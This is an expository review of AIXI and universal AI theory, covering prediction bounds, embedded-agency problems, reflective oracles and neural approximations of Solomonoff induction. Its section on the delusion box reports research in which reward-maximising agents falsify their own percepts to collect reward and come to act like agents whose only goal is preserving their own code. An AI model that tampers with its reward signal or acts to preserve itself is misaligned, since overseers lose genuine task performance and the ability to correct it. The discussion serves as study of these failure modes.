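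The standard method averages the experts' forecasts, giving less weight to experts with larger losses. If the loss in each round is the difference between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1, a well-tuned version has a regret of at most √(*n* ln N / 2) after *n* rounds with N experts. With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, this is about 1,860, or less than 0.002 per round. The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, including incomputable ones. Solomonoff induction has the same kind of guarantee under logarithmic loss.

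Without the assumption that physics is computable, the learner has no assurance that it will predict well. If nature always picks the outcome that the learner considers less likely, as in Putnam's construction, the learner loses at least half a point per round, or 500,000 points in a million rounds. The theorem still guarantees that the learner does nearly as well as the best of the 1,000 experts. This implies that even the best expert lost more than 498,000 points, so none of them predicted much better than chance.

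Without the assumption that physics is computable, we lose the guarantee of convergence to the truth, since the truth may not be computable. We also have to give up Hutter's conclusion that we probably live in a simple universe. Leuenberger hoped that limiting science to computable models might still be enough to prove Occam's razor. But the regret bound for a finite set of experts is the same for every expert, so it doesn't favor simple ones.

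AIXI has no guarantee comparable to the predictor's bound for an arbitrary world, because it must act as well as predict. The bound compares forecasts of the same outcomes, so after each round the learner knows how every expert would have done. An agent that pulls a lever never learns what it would have received if it had left the lever alone, and if the lever kills it, it cannot go back and follow better advice.

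Even for prediction, the bound requires that the world being predicted never alter the learner's record of the experts' scores. But a physical learner has to store that record in matter, which that world can alter.

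## The assumption that the agent stands outside the physical world

In AIXI's definition, the agent sends actions to the environment and receives percepts from it, and the two interact in no other way. No event in the environment can alter the agent's memory, slow its calculation or change how it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running his mind. They call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.

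Any physical machine is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it models and acts on. A computer, for example, stores its record of the past as electric charges, which heat, a stray particle or a technician can change. The machine is also far smaller than its world, which limits what it can remember. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) builds an agent out of part of a simulated environment and proves that the agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state space. A memory of 100 bits can distinguish at most 2^100 histories, while AIXI's calculation uses the whole history, however long it grows.

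Treating the agent as separate from the physical world is a useful simplification in many cases. Laurent Orseau, who proved that AIXI stops exploring, said in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that one can safely do so for a brain that never breaks, ages or reacts to drugs, heat or magnetic fields. If the brain can change in these ways, the agent may come to choose its actions differently from how it assumes it will. AIXI's formula explicitly assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best action until its last step, because the formula takes a maximum over actions at every future step.

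This assumption creates several problems. A defender can reply to each that a universal learner would discover the truth from experience, but this reply works better for some problems than for others.

### A world that contains AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are all computable, but AIXI itself is not, so none of them contains AIXI. This would be harmless if a machine running AIXI affected the world only through its actions, because every hypothesis takes those as inputs. But a physical machine also draws power and gives off heat, in amounts that depend on its calculations. If one of its sensors is a thermometer, its percepts depend on an incomputable process. The proof that AIXI learns to predict its own reward requires the true environment to be among its hypotheses, so the proof no longer applies.

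Bounded versions have a similar problem. AIXItl takes far longer to choose an action than it allows any candidate program to run, so no program within its time limit could simulate it step by step. With 100-bit programs, the simulation would exceed the limit by a factor of about 10^30.

Commenters on Nate Soares's LessWrong post *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* debated whether AIXI could nevertheless learn that it has a body. One argued that some programs in the universal prior simulate a room containing a robot whose choices come close to AIXI's. If these programs predict AIXI's camera images well, AIXI will assign them more probability and will in effect have learned that it is such a robot. Another replied that each of these programs must contain an approximation of AIXI, which has to become more accurate, and therefore longer, as observations accumulate.

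An agent can learn most of what it needs to know about its body from experience, just as people learn a great deal about their brains without an exact model of one. But this does not restore the guarantee of a finite error bound. The bound is finite because the true law has a fixed length, and here a series of ever longer approximations replaces that law.

### The anvil problem

An agent that assumes its calculations happen outside the physical world has no obvious reason to protect the computer it runs on. In the standard example, a robot running AIXI drops an anvil on its own hardware to see what will happen. Its formula is based on the assumption that it will still be choosing actions afterwards.

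Orseau replies that AIXI can foresee part of the damage. The robot's sensors and motors belong to the environment, so AIXI can predict that an anvil will destroy them and that it will then receive no more percepts or rewards. AIXI also has hypotheses in which its actions stop affecting the world at some point. It can therefore represent its destruction as a lost connection to the world, but not as the end of its reasoning.

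Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that the mathematics already contains a more direct representation of death. Because some programs in the universal prior stop printing, the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this chance exactly like the chance of entering a state where the reward is zero forever.

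Because death is worth 0, the agent's behaviour depends on how the designer numbers the rewards. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.6 at each of its ten remaining steps. Living is worth 6 and death 0, so it avoids the anvil. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −4 and death is still worth 0, so the agent seeks out the anvil. In most of reinforcement learning, this subtraction would make no difference because it lowers the value of every policy equally, but here it doesn't change the value of death. Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows the law of its environment.

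Experience is a poor guide to the risk of death, because an agent never observes its own death. Suppose AIXI initially considers two worlds equally likely, a safe one and one that kills it with a probability of 10 per cent at every step. If it is still alive after 50 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of only 0.5 per cent and estimates its risk of dying at the next step at 0.05 per cent. In the dangerous world, the true risk is still 10 per cent. The estimate follows Bayes' rule, because only one agent in 194 survives that long in the dangerous world. Martin and colleagues prove in general that AIXI's estimate of the risk from its own course of action falls to zero, whatever the true risk is. The estimate can stay high for actions that AIXI has never tried, so it may still avoid dropping an anvil on itself.

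A defender of AIXI can fairly say that no agent learns from a fatal mistake, and that people avoid anvils because of inborn fears and what they have seen happen to others. AIXI could likewise watch an anvil crush other computers, or a guardian could protect it while it learns. To this extent, the anvil problem is one of the traps that face any agent with a single life.

Suppose a blow leaves the computer running but makes it choose its actions at random for an hour. AIXI's record then contains an hour of random actions, but AIXI learns nothing about its reliability from them, because it treats its past actions as given and updates its hypotheses only on percepts. It continues to plan as if it will act perfectly after the next blow. A hypothesis in which the blow scrambles the motors would not fit the record either, since the motors obeyed every command.

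The agent also faces problems if the world can change its memory. Orseau said that agents seem to have difficulty in general detecting such changes, and that no deterministic policy, such as AIXI's, can always be optimal when they are possible.

### Two agents of equal power

If two AIXIs meet, each is part of the other's environment. Neither has a hypothesis that describes the other exactly, because both are incomputable. Bounded agents cannot simply simulate each other either. If each simulated the other step by step before acting, each would need more time than the other, which is impossible.

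In game theory, a player's beliefs have a grain of truth if they give a positive probability to the other players' actual behavior. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who meet this condition and respond as well as they can to their beliefs will learn to predict one another. The condition is hard to meet because the best response to a large class of strategies usually lies outside the class. For example, AIXI is the best response to all computable environments but is not computable, so it lies outside that class. Adding AIXI to the class doesn't help, because the best response to the larger class may be even harder to compute.

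AIXI can still learn some things about an equally powerful agent, such as that the agent plays one move more often than another. Such regularities may be enough for AIXI to play well, but no theorem guarantees that its predictions will converge.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what happens when an agent can control its own percepts. The paper places a programmable device, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent sends the box a program that can replace the percepts the agent would have received from the world. A robot that rewires its camera or the chip that delivers its reward has this kind of control over its percepts.

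They compared four agents that differ in what they try to maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it programs the box to show |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner, such as AIXI | Reward | The highest reward at every step |
| Goal seeker | Early success at a goal defined by its observations | The shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Predictor | Correct predictions | An easily predictable sequence |
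| Knowledge seeker | Hypotheses ruled out by observation | Nothing for long, because the box would hide the world |

Suppose a reinforcement learner's rewards range from 0 to 1, it believes with probability P that the box exists, and it expects an average reward of *r* without using it. Its expected average reward is at least P if it uses the box and at most P · *r* + (1 − P) if it doesn't, where the upper limit assumes the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. This threshold is two thirds if *r* is 0.5, and 91 per cent if *r* is 0.9.

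Experience makes this problem worse. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. An agent that never found the box would keep working for its genuine reward. AIXI makes no mistake when it uses the box, since its formula counts only the rewards it receives. Ring and Orseau offer most of these results as informal arguments rather than theorems.

If the world can alter an agent, the agent can lose reward as a result. Ring and Orseau argue that, under certain conditions, an optimal reinforcement learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code, because it can get the maximum reward for as long as its code survives. Their argument covers a special case in which the only alternative to the agent's code is a simple program that always receives zero reward.

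Orseau says the knowledge seeker is an exception because an agent cannot learn anything new from data it has chosen. His first version of this agent worked only in worlds without chance, and could have watched a detuned television forever because it treated noise as information. In 2013 he was completing a version with Tor Lattimore and Hutter that avoids this problem, though few people want a machine whose only goal is learning.

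Another remedy is to define the agent's utility over the state of the world instead of its percepts. Bill Hibbard proposes this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. A robot that wants a clean room gains nothing from a false picture of one if its model of the room remains accurate. Hibbard accepts that this remedy depends on an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail. If it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, it may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. In *Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth likewise calls the reward signal "a product of its time" that other utility functions could replace. He adds that choosing a function that matches human values is roughly as hard as the whole alignment problem.

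A related danger is that an agent might rewrite its own goals. Everitt and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its present utility function. A reward maximiser can meet both conditions and still use the delusion box, because its present utility function already favours the box.

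### Space-time embedded agents

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary between agent and environment in two stages. A space-embedded agent keeps its code and memory in the environment, which can read and change them, but an external machine still runs the code. For a space-time-embedded agent, the environment also runs the code, so it determines how fast the agent thinks and whether the agent continues to exist.

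Let π₁ be the bits that a programmer first writes into some block of memory, and πₜ the contents of the agent's part of the world at step *t*. The value of a history is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · *u*(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)],

where the sum runs over all possible contents πₜ. Here ρ is the probability that the world produces those contents next, *u* is the utility of the history and γₜ is the discount. The best agent is the π₁ with the highest value among all those of at most *l* bits.

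Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a certain pattern, its "heart", and its utility is 1 for every step that the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside the square may destroy the heart. Suppose one design keeps the heart alive for 40 steps in half of the likely surroundings and for 10 steps in the other half, while a second design keeps it alive for 30 steps in all of them. If later steps are not discounted, the second design is the better agent, because it averages 30 steps and the first averages 25. The heart does not have to stay in its original cells, and the agent's code does not have to mention the utility function.

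This definition makes the agent mortal and limits its resources to those of its world. It also avoids the question of how an agent should reason about itself, since it ranks programs only by what happens after someone starts them. But it gives up most of what made AIXI a theory of learning. The equation no longer includes actions and observations, and after the first step nothing marks where the agent ends and the rest of the world begins. The only remaining choice is which π₁ the programmers start, and Orseau and Ring point out that the programmers are part of the world too. They also note that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement learner can match every other agent in all environments, because for any learner there is an environment that gives no reward to an agent with that learner's code.

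The largest gap concerns ρ, the law of the universe. AIXI's formula includes a method for learning such a law from percepts. Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that Orseau and Ring's formula has no such method, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* describes the missing piece as a way to infer from sensory data a universe that contains and computes the agent. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Orseau had answered a similar complaint by blaming the real world rather than the framework.

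His answer is a fair defence of the definition's realism. But the definition specifies the best of all programs of *l* bits, and someone would have to find that program. No programmer inside the universe has the resources to find it by exhaustive search for any useful value of *l*.

### Reflective oracles

A less drastic approach keeps actions and percepts but enlarges the class of hypotheses to include the agent. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano showed how to do this with a reflective oracle. Given a machine and a probability *p*, this imaginary device tells whether the machine will print a 1 with probability greater than *p*, a question no program can answer in general. The machine may itself consult the oracle.

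A reflective oracle avoids the contradictions that such questions seem to create, because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly *p*. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine will print a 1 with a probability above one half, then prints a 0 if the answer is "yes" and a 1 if the answer is "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong, and so would always answering "no". But if the oracle says "yes" half the time, the machine prints a 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so a random answer is allowed. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that consistent answers exist for all such machines at once.

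The agent's hypotheses can then be all the environments that a machine with this oracle can simulate. Such a machine can also carry out the best response to a mixture of these environments, provided it can break ties at random. The agent's own strategy is therefore in the class it reasons about, so two such agents each assign some probability to the other's actual strategy, a condition called a "grain of truth". In a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, both players can consistently expect even odds and toss their coins.

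Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, since no one has shown the same for the original. They think its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation. They do not know how it would treat a chance to improve itself, since an agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a faster computer.

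A grain of truth helps an agent predict what happens under the policy it follows, but a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent from ever trying a better policy.

The same self-reference arises for agents that do not model their environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that learns only to predict its own future reward after each action. That reward depends on the agent's later choices, which depend on its predictions, so its hypotheses must include the effects of its own policy. Kim and Lee also use a reflective oracle to meet this condition. They prove that their agent, which occasionally acts at random, eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible reward.

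### Predicting one's own actions

The simplest way to put AIXI inside its world is to treat actions and percepts as a single string and apply Solomonoff induction to all of it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It treats its own actions as evidence, giving more weight to hypotheses that predicted them.

Wyeth and Hutter tested the idea on an environment that copies each action, 0 or 1, into the next percept. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. They prove that, for some incomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never converges on the rule, even though the rule is simple. The predictor models the actions as well as the percepts, and an adversary can choose actions that spoil its predictions.

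The failure depends on whether the predictor's probabilities add up to one at each step. If they are rescaled to do so, the predictor learns every deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter also note that joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce the harmful sequence, so nobody knows how well it would behave.

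Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, developed self-prediction into a general theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their theory replaces AIXI's hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about universes. An environment describes how percepts respond to actions, while a universe also describes the agent's actions, including how the agent learns.

Facts about the agent then become evidence about others. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of two copies of an AI that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. An agent defects if it treats the other copy's choice as independent of its own. If it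 instead expects the other copy to make the same choice with probability *p*, it scores 3*p* on average by cooperating and 5 − 4*p* by defecting, so it cooperates if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Critics object that an action can be good news without causing anything good. For example, visiting a doctor is evidence of illness, but staying at home does not cure it. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is rational for embedded agents because similar agents tend to act alike.

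Their first main results assume a grain of truth, here meaning that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. Under this assumption, the agents' predictions converge to the truth, and their behaviour approaches what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are connected with those of others. The paper then uses reflective oracles to construct a class that contains all computable universes and satisfies the assumption. It also proves that, under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. The prior favours a universe with two similar agents over one with two unrelated agents because its description is shorter.

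Self-prediction addresses damage that ordinary AIXI cannot learn about. If blows to the computer have repeatedly led to blunders, the agent gives more weight to a universe in which blows cause blunders. It can use this knowledge if it evaluates an action by predicting what it will do later. An earlier agent called Self-AIXI works this way, planning only one step ahead.

The framework still relies on unlimited computation and on the true universe being among the hypotheses. Agents can also reach an equilibrium of beliefs while being wrong about actions they never take. Self-prediction gives a reward maximiser no reason to avoid the delusion box, and a more accurate model of its own hardware may even make the box easier to find.

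### Wolpert's limits on inference

In 2008, David Wolpert published theorems about any device that observes, predicts or remembers from within the universe. He describes such a device by its setup and the yes-or-no conclusion it reaches. The device can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about that quantity, some setup guarantees a correct conclusion.

Every device fails to infer some quantity. For example, if the question is whether the device's own conclusion will be "no", then "yes" and "no" are both wrong. Two devices also cannot always infer each other's conclusions if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. If they could, the first could be set up to agree with the second's conclusion while the second was set up to contradict the first's, which is impossible.

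These proofs assume nothing about the laws of physics or about computing power, so they would apply even to an incomputable agent like AIXI if it were part of the world. They show that no device can be guaranteed to answer every question correctly, but a device can still be right about nearly everything that matters to it. Reflective oracles are therefore consistent with the proofs. For the machine that contradicts its own forecast, the oracle gives the right probability, one half, but does not predict which bit the machine will print.

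### Bennett's charge of computational dualism

Michael Timothy Bennett objects to the very idea of intelligent software. What a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so he argues that a claim about the program alone has no definite meaning. The same string of bits might play chess well on one computer and print nonsense on another. He calls the mistake computational dualism because it separates software from hardware as Descartes separated mind from body.

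A contributor to the LessWrong debate made a similar point about AIXItl. Any robot that runs it needs a router, which turns sensor data into input for the program and turns the program's output into movement. If the router cannot carry out "move right", no program can make up for that, however intelligent.

The charge is correct for programs but only partly correct for the Legg–Hutter score. The score applies to a policy, and two computers that run different code may follow the same policy, so the computer that runs the agent doesn't affect the score of a given policy. Leike and Hutter proved that the score does depend on the reference machine that weights the environments. A physical computer also follows a policy only while it works properly, so a score for software alone leaves out the chance that the hardware will fail or that someone will interfere with it.

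Bennett proposes treating the agent as part of its environment and measuring intelligence by how well it generalises. He would also have the agent choose the weakest hypothesis that fits the data, meaning the one that rules out the least, instead of the shortest. This removes program length from the theory, but how much a hypothesis rules out depends on which statements the agent can express. Bennett ties those statements to the agent's physical body, so his measure also applies to a particular machine and not to software in general.

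*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) calls the clear distinction between agent and environment the first strong assumption in the standard definition of intelligence. It objects to the distinction for a different reason, which is that intelligent agents do not appear ready-made. A theory that starts with a finished agent cannot explain how one forms. Orseau and Ring's framework at least lets one ask which universes would be likely to produce a given set of bits.

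## What the theories say about systems that have been built

No computer can run AIXI, so researchers first replaced its two parts, the universal predictor and the exhaustive planner, with algorithms that need less computation. Later they also trained neural networks on the output of many different programs to predict roughly as Solomonoff induction would.

### A direct approximation of AIXI

Veness, Ng and colleagues built an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that replaces both parts (*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, 2009). Its predictor uses context trees instead of all programs. A context tree predicts the next bit from the bits just before it, called the context, and the length of the context can depend on what those bits are. For each context, the tree counts the 0s and 1s that have followed it and estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (number of 1s + ½) / (number of 0s and 1s + 1).

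Suppose that after an initial 1, the next eight bits are 01010101. A tree that doesn't condition on earlier bits has counts of four 0s and four 1s, so it gives a probability of 0.5 that the next bit is 0. A tree that conditions on the previous bit gives a probability of 0.9, because the last bit was 1 and a 0 followed each of the four earlier 1s. The eight bits were 70 times as probable under the second tree as under the first. If both trees started with equal weights, their weighted average gives a 0 a probability of 0.89.

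The number of possible trees rises from five to 458,330 when the limit on context length rises from two bits to five. The agent averages over all of them with context tree weighting, an algorithm from 1995. The algorithm keeps its counts in one large tree and, for each new bit, updates only the nodes that match the latest context, which is six nodes if the limit is five bits. It gives more weight to trees with fewer branches, which replaces Solomonoff's preference for short programs.

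With four actions and 16-bit observations, an exhaustive planner would face about 5 × 10^21 possible futures for a plan of only four steps, even without counting the rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW samples a few hundred of them instead:

1. It picks an action that has done well in earlier samples or that it has rarely sampled.
2. It draws the next percept from its predictor and updates the predictor as if the percept had really arrived.
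3. It continues in this way until it reaches a situation that no earlier sample covered, then acts at random up to its horizon.
4. It adds the total reward to the average for each action it tried, undoes the updates and starts again.

When sampling ends, the agent takes the action with the highest average. Because the predictor learns from imagined percepts, an action that would reveal something useful leads to better choices later in the sample. The agent can therefore value experiments for the same reason AIXI does.

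Veness and his co-authors tested the agent on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and other games, without giving it the rules. In one version of rock, paper, scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The best policy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. Scissors breaks even on average and the paper that follows always wins, so this policy earns an average of 0.25 points per round. A player who looks only one move ahead has no reason to prefer scissors, and earns 0.1 if it chooses at random until the opponent wins with rock. The agent came close to the best possible play in most of the small games. In a version of Pac-Man that gave it 16 bits per step about nearby walls, ghosts and food, it learned to find food and flee from ghosts, but not to chase them when a power pill made them harmless.

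*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on the same agent, claims that the design keeps most of AIXI's generality. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the agent an efficient approximation of AIXI. These descriptions fit the program, which contains nothing specific to mazes or cards, better than they fit its hypotheses, which are limited to context trees. Veness and colleagues proved that the predictor's total squared error is at most −ln *w* + D for every model in its class, where *w* is the model's initial weight and D measures how far the model's predictions diverge from the truth. The bound is useful only if some context tree predicts the world well.

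No context tree of a practical size would predict a robot's camera input well. The trees in the MC-AIXI-CTW experiments used at most the previous 96 bits, while a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096. A deeper tree would not help much, because it treats every context separately. Changing one pixel may produce a context that is new to the tree, and nothing learned from the almost identical image carries over. MC-AIXI-CTW showed that AIXI's formula could inspire a working program, but the program did not scale to rich observations.

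### Training on random programs

MC-AIXI-CTW relies on a class of hypotheses for which a fast way to compute the average was already known. A neural network can instead learn the average from examples. Suppose half of its training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. The network is trained to minimise its logarithmic loss on the next toss, without being told which coin produced each sequence. Nine in ten of the sequences that start with heads come from the first coin, so a second head follows 82 per cent of the time. After one head, the network therefore does best by predicting 0.82, which is also the probability given by Bayes' rule.

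After training, the network's weights stay fixed, but its predictions adapt to each new sequence. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the computation for applying Bayes' rule is done in advance, during training. The frequency of each source in the training data serves as that source's prior probability. If the sources are random programs on a universal machine, a perfect network would make the same predictions as Solomonoff induction.

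In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained five kinds of neural network, each in three sizes, on the output of random programs in BrainPhoque, a universal programming language with seven instructions. They trained each network on about 64 million sequences. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output, so even a perfect network would have learned only a time-limited version of the universal prior.

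Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for such data, so the researchers used the length of the program that generated each sequence to calculate an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss. All the networks had losses below this bound, although they never saw the programs. But the bound is loose, and nobody knows how far below it the ideal predictor's loss would be. The result shows that the networks found many of the patterns, but not how close they came to Solomonoff induction.

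A stricter test used sequences generated by random context trees, for which context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian answer. The large transformers, the type of network behind most language models, matched this answer almost perfectly, as did the large LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. However, this did not guarantee Bayesian behaviour on sequences longer than the 256 symbols used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the LSTMs performed fairly well and the transformers failed, while context tree weighting works at any length.

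Transformers trained only on random programs also did somewhat better than chance on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues call this transfer remarkable in the text but describe the gain in accuracy as small in a caption.

Most random programs print nothing of interest. "Learning Universal Predictors" proves that programs can be drawn from almost any computable distribution that gives every program some chance, and their outputs will still follow the universal prior of some universal machine. A better distribution yielded 137 times as many interesting programs. The theorem means that choosing the distribution amounts to choosing a reference machine. Critics of Solomonoff induction object that this choice is arbitrary, but an engineer can make it to suit a purpose, for instance by favouring programs that resemble human tasks.

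### Language models as approximate universal predictors

Language models also learn by minimising logarithmic loss, but on text that people wrote. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) argues that such training tends towards the same result, because a varied collection of text, code and mathematics contains the output of many different processes.

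Any predictor can work as a file compressor, by using fewer bits for symbols to which it assigns high probability. If a language model has learned to find patterns in general, it should also compress data that look nothing like text. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, for one gigabyte of each kind of data.

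| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general-purpose program | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG, designed for images | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC, designed for audio | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on text | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, trained on text | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting the model's own size | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

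The small transformer learned only about text, since it more than doubled the size of images and speech when compressing them. Chinchilla compressed both better than programs designed for them. This supports the claim that a large model learns general methods for finding patterns, because knowledge of English would not help it predict the brightness of pixels.

The last row includes Chinchilla's own size, 140 gigabytes. Solomonoff's theory also counts the length of the program that explains the data, and by that standard gzip does better on one gigabyte of text. But the same model can be reused on more text. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla saves about 0.4 gigabytes more than gzip on every gigabyte, so it would make up for its own size after about 350 gigabytes.

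In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for models small enough to compete with standard compression programs even when the model's size is added to that of the compressed data. They trained transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, image or audio data. Models with up to 20 million parameters beat the standard programs by this stricter measure, but only on kinds of data they had trained on. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data therefore seems to appear between 20 million and a billion parameters, though the training data also differed between the two studies.

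Another test checks directly for Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian who gives heads a probability of 0.7 must expect, on average, to give it 0.7 after seeing the next toss, because otherwise she should change her estimate now. Falck and colleagues checked a condition of this kind in leading language models and found systematic violations. Genewein and colleagues reply that their theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network. The reply is correct, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any deviation can be attributed to imperfect training.

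*Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, cited earlier for its theorem about predictors that fail badly in rare worlds, also bounds prediction error in common ones. Let η be the gap in total logarithmic loss between a trained network and the ideal Bayesian mixture. The paper proves that when tasks are as common in use as they were in training, the gap adds only an amount proportional to η to the average prediction error. If no task is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the error is at most proportional to log C + Cη. For a gap of 0.01 bits and tasks that become 1,000 times as common, both terms are about 10. The same model can therefore do well on broad benchmarks and badly on tasks that were rare in its training data. The bound also gives a reason to add artificial training examples of rare but important tasks, because they lower C.

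The forum post *deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction* sketches how training a large network by gradual adjustment might approximate Solomonoff induction over the functions the network can represent. Lucius, who gave the talk the post is based on, says the derivation involves "a lot of hand waving", so it is a suggestion rather than a result.

### From prediction to action

A model that predicts well can still act badly, because training on records of other people's actions may lead it to predict the results of its own actions incorrectly. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and the records show an expert who knows where it is and always opens the correct door. Every choice in the records therefore wins the prize. If a model trained on them opens the left door, it will treat that choice as evidence that the prize is on the left and predict a win with certainty, although its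 real chance is one half.

Genewein and colleagues call such errors causal delusions. More records of the same expert would not correct them, but a model that opened doors itself would soon learn that it often finds nothing. Pedro Ortega has proposed a version of Solomonoff induction that treats the agent's own actions as free choices and learns only from the world's responses. He proved a limit on how far its behaviour can differ from the behaviour it is meant to reproduce, but no one had tested the proposal experimentally when the review appeared in May 2026.

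AIXI combines prediction with planning, and chess shows how much planning can add. The open-source program Leela Chess Zero was rated 2,418 when it chose moves using only its estimate of each resulting position. When it sampled 400 continuations first, its rating rose to 2,858, enough to win about 93 per cent of the points in a match against the version without sampling. But a network can also learn some of what planning provides. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a program that searches ahead, and it reached 2,299 without searching, compared with 2,935 for Stockfish.

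Kim and Lee's agent AIQI shows that a universal agent can do without explicit planning. It learns only to predict its own reward over the next *H* steps, and it usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Like much of practical reinforcement learning, AIQI is model-free, meaning that it estimates the value of each action directly. AIXI and the other universal agents that followed it are model-based, meaning that they predict percepts and use those predictions to choose actions.

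The agent cannot check a prediction until the *H* steps it covers have passed, so it rotates among several predictors. If *H* is 10 and there are ten predictors, one of them handles steps 3, 13, 23 and so on. By step 23, the agent knows every reward from step 13 to step 22 and can correct that predictor with their total before using it again.

If the truth is among its hypotheses and its settings are suitable, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of both the best possible reward and the highest expected reward under the prior, which is AIXI's own standard. Unlike a Bayesian planner with a suitable prior, AIQI is not always self-optimising. Kim and Lee used the same methods to remove some strong assumptions from an earlier proof about Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions.

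These results bring the theory's algorithm closer in form to those used in practice, but not in the amount of computation it needs. The theory still relies on a reflective oracle, and the theorem gives no time by which its guarantee must hold. Because the agent never stops taking random actions, it would also eventually pull the deadly lever from the discussion of AIXI.

### Pretraining plus planning

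In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues combine these findings into an argument about current AI:

1. A large network trained to predict varied data approximates a Bayesian average over the processes that produced the data.
2. With enough capacity and sufficiently diverse data, this average approaches Solomonoff's.
3. AIXI consists of a universal predictor and a planner, and the work on Self-AIXI and AIQI suggests that the predictor can take over most of the planner's job.
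4. A pretrained network with planning added therefore follows AIXI's recipe, and could in principle reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle.

They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and accept that fundamental shortcomings of the present approach may soon become apparent. They list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of present models. They also do not settle how much of the planning required by AIXI's recipe comes from the software that turns language models into agents.

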